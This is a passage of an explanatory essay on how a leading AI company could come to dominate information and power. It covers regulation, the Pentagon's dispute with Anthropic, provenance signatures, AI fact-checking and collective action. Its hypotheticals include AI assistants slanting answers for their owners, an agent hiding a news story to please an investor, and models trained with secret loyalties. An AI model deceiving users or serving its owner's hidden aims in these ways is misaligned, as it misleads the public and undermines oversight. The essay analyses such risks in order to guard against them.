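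| EU order to share search data | Duty began in March 2024 | Sharing due from January 2027 unless a court suspends it |
| EU designation of ChatGPT | OpenAI reported 120 million EU search users in October 2025 | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| FTC inquiry into AI companies | Official confirmed it in September 2026 | Subpoenas issued; no findings yet |

OpenAI's new duties will start fifteen months after it reported 120 million users. If AI progress became ten times faster, a delay of that length would allow as much progress as more than twelve years at the old pace. A regulator that started work only after a leader had pulled ahead would then have little hope of catching up.

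Slow laws are more useful as preparation than as a response to an emergency. If auditors are examining ChatGPT every year and rival assistants work properly on Android before anyone gains a large lead, the leader will have to get around those protections from the start.

### What a government can demand of a developer

A government can act much faster when it uses its powers as a customer and a military authority, as the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) did in its dispute with Anthropic. The department already ran Claude on its classified networks. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

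Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. His other threat was to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would apply the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night.

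Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

The government needed only days to threaten a leading developer's business, and a rival was ready to take the developer's place. A company in that position is far from having decisive control. The courts also acted quickly, because judges can issue temporary orders long before they decide a case. But the government was trying to remove limits on its own use of AI, not to stop a leader from gaining too much power, and using AI for mass surveillance could help a state find out who was keeping or spreading forbidden information.

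The threat was credible partly because the government could manage without Claude, although Trump allowed the military six months to replace it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how a state could become dependent on an AI company. If AI can attack software, commit fraud or wage war faster than people can respond, police and armies will need AI to defend against it. If one company's systems are far better than all others, police and armies may have to rely on that company even for protection against its own AI, and expelling it would leave the country defenceless.

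A leader might also prevent officials from wanting to act. Hadshar gave Qureshi an example in which American elections continue, but party committees choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems built by large technology companies. The candidates who win approve of what the companies are doing. Voters accept this because the state is making them richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. The companies don't have to defeat the army in this scenario because no one orders it to act against them.

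### When oversight hands power to officials

A government strong enough to restrain a leader could also take over the leader's power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer oversight of AI companies might make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. If the Defense Production Act allowed a president to direct how a popular assistant worked, the president could slant the news in a way no American president has been able to.

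Governments already try to influence what AI assistants tell people. China requires them to uphold socialist values, and an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of what it calls ideological bias, including "woke AI". The order covers only the government's own purchases, but a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to please the officials who decide what counts as bias, and it may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model.

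Even the audits that look for secret loyalties have this drawback. Hadshar described to Qureshi a well-meaning company that secretly adds a way to disable its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit would remove that protection along with any loyalty to a corrupt executive. She has no general answer about whom to trust. She imagines that some people would prefer Google to the US government as dictator of the world because they think Google is more competent, while others would prefer the government because voters and courts can restrain it.

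Cotra proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise and an outside body to check compliance. This would help in a country with decent laws, but in North Korea a law-abiding AI would report people for watching South Korean dramas. The proposal works only if the leader cannot rewrite the law, which again depends on courts and legislatures that can block such changes.

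### Whether rivals and local models would be good enough

Users who want to leave the leader need another assistant to switch to. Besides the large American and Chinese companies, they can choose an independent supplier such as Mistral in France, or a model from a national project. In September 2025 Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with published training data and methods. A foreign company can't withdraw Apertus or secretly change it. But it was well behind the best commercial models, and it was trained on Nvidia chips, so the project still depended on an American supplier. A national model also offers people little protection against their own government.

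A newsroom can go further and run an open-weight model on its own computer, where the leader can't monitor it or switch it off. In June, these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. That lag matters less for catching slanted answers than for preventing break-ins. A reporter checking whether an assistant has left out the poisoned river needs a model that can search, read and compare documents, and last year's model can do that well. But the defenders of an archive under attack may need to find security flaws that only the newest model can detect.

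Developers may also stop publishing open-weight models if the models become too valuable or too dangerous, and governments could forbid their release. Existing copies would keep working, but after a few years of rapid progress they might be far less capable than the leader's models.

Access to other models won't help users much if their personal agents become too inconvenient to leave. Max von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, argues that companies treat agents as a way to keep customers now that people can easily switch between models. He still considers the market competitive, and wants governments to act while it is. He suggests requiring agents to work with competing services, so that people can switch, and to act in their users' interests instead of their owners'. Such a duty would make it unlawful for an agent to hide the river story to please an investor, though someone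 would still have to discover that it had done so.

### Signed files and AI fact-checkers

A camera or editing program can now attach a signed record to a file. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the camera or program calculates a hash of the photograph, adds details such as when and how it was taken, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signer held the secret key and that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed. With this check, a reader could confirm that nobody had altered a signed photograph of dead fish, even if the leader's assistant called it a fake.

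The signature doesn't prove that the factory killed the fish, and it fails if someone obtains a valid signature for a false image. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture that it hadn't taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates. Platforms also have to preserve the signed records. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight social media platforms in October 2025, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video wasn't real. A leader that owned a popular platform could remove the records, although a newspaper could still publish them on its own website.

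AI tools for checking claims could reach people who would never inspect a signature. AI persuasion can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

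Ordinary fact-checking has been less successful. The same year, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. It identified most of the false headlines, but on average its checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that it wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when it said it was unsure. If hurried users take "unsure" as mild support, an owner could make a fact-checker favour the factory without having it state a falsehood. A checking tool is a useful defence only if the leader doesn't control the model it runs on.

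### Putting the best AI in the hands of courts and journalists

Hadshar told Qureshi that she leans towards measures that help society understand events and strengthen its checks and balances, though she is unsure about priorities because so few people have studied the subject. She is especially interested in AI tools for making sense of the world and in ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI systems. The 80,000 Hours article suggests that companies share the most capable AI with everyone where this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors.

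In her Apex AI scenario, a forecast of economic collapse helped defeat the president's attempt to block a merger. With equally good AI from another company, a congressional committee's staff could have changed the assumptions and rerun the forecast to see whether the collapse depended on a single doubtful number. A judge could test a company's technical evidence in the same way. Reporters could search thousands of pages of government contracts quickly enough to find payments to a leader before a vote instead of months after it.

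Access wouldn't be enough without people who know how to use it. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such questions, although other agencies have since taken on some of that work. The source of the model matters too, because if courts, legislators and newspapers all used the leader's model, a slant in it could affect all of them at once. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk, as long as they hadn't trained their models on one another's answers.

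Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell every model that they use internally. This would prevent a leader from secretly keeping its best systems for itself, and a court would not have to rely on the company's goodwill for access. It would do less to equalise computing power, because the leader might run a million copies of a model while a newspaper could afford ten.

### Whether a shared interest is enough

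The main reason for optimism is that almost everyone would lose if a single AI leader dominated information. The 80,000 Hours article includes most of today's powerful people in this group, since they could lose out to rivals. Politicians, generals, newspaper owners and competing AI companies all have money or authority they could use to resist. AI could also help large numbers of people organise. Hadshar told Qureshi that the majority might become more powerful than ever if AI tools let it coordinate quickly.

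Yet people often fail to act on a shared interest. Suppose a leader depends on 100 large customers, and its plan will fail if 60 of them leave. Leaving costs each customer $1 million, and the plan, if it succeeds, will cost each of them $10 million. A customer that considers only its own money will leave only if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that its departure will decide whether the plan fails. If it expects 80 others to leave, or only 20, its own choice won't change the outcome, and it saves $1 million by staying. All 100 may therefore stay, even though each would be better off if everyone left.

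A law requiring everyone to act can solve this problem, as can a public agreement that takes effect only once 60 customers have signed. Both take time and require people to recognise the danger. Fast progress would leave less time, and secrecy would hide the danger until late. Dependence would raise the cost of leaving, perhaps from $1 million to more than the $10 million at stake, and then even a customer whose choice would decide the outcome would stay. The owner of a popular assistant could also make each customer believe that the others were content, without changing anybody's opinion of the plan.

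Some of those best placed to stop a leader also profit from it, as SpaceX does by renting computing power to Anthropic. Hadshar doubts that people will suddenly act sensibly when they see how bad things could get, because she sees little sign that they have done so before. She may be too pessimistic, since governments did break up Standard Oil and AT&T, and hundreds of European companies and public bodies are now looking for alternatives to American cloud services. But the AT&T breakup came only in 1984, after the company had dominated American telephones for most of a century.

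### The price of wide access

Giving many people powerful AI also gives it to some who will use it to do harm. A model that can find security flaws for an archive can also find them for a criminal attacking a hospital. The 80,000 Hours article concedes that if only one organisation controlled the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would be less likely to get help with biological weapons. A sole developer would also have less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. Cotra sees any attempt to keep several companies level as a trade-off with safety, because a closer race leaves each company less time to make sure its AI is under control.

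A strict version of her rule about selling internal models would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone at once, without giving defenders a head start, or to stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but the leader could then claim that all its best models were dangerous. Open weights are even harder to manage, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards.

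Giving early access to a limited group is a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to choose the group. A leader could leave out a court investigating it, and a government could leave out the opposition. Legislators could remove that discretion by naming the recipients in advance, for example the courts, every party in the legislature and several independent auditors. Each additional recipient would make it harder to shield the leader from scrutiny, but would also give spies another place to steal the model from.
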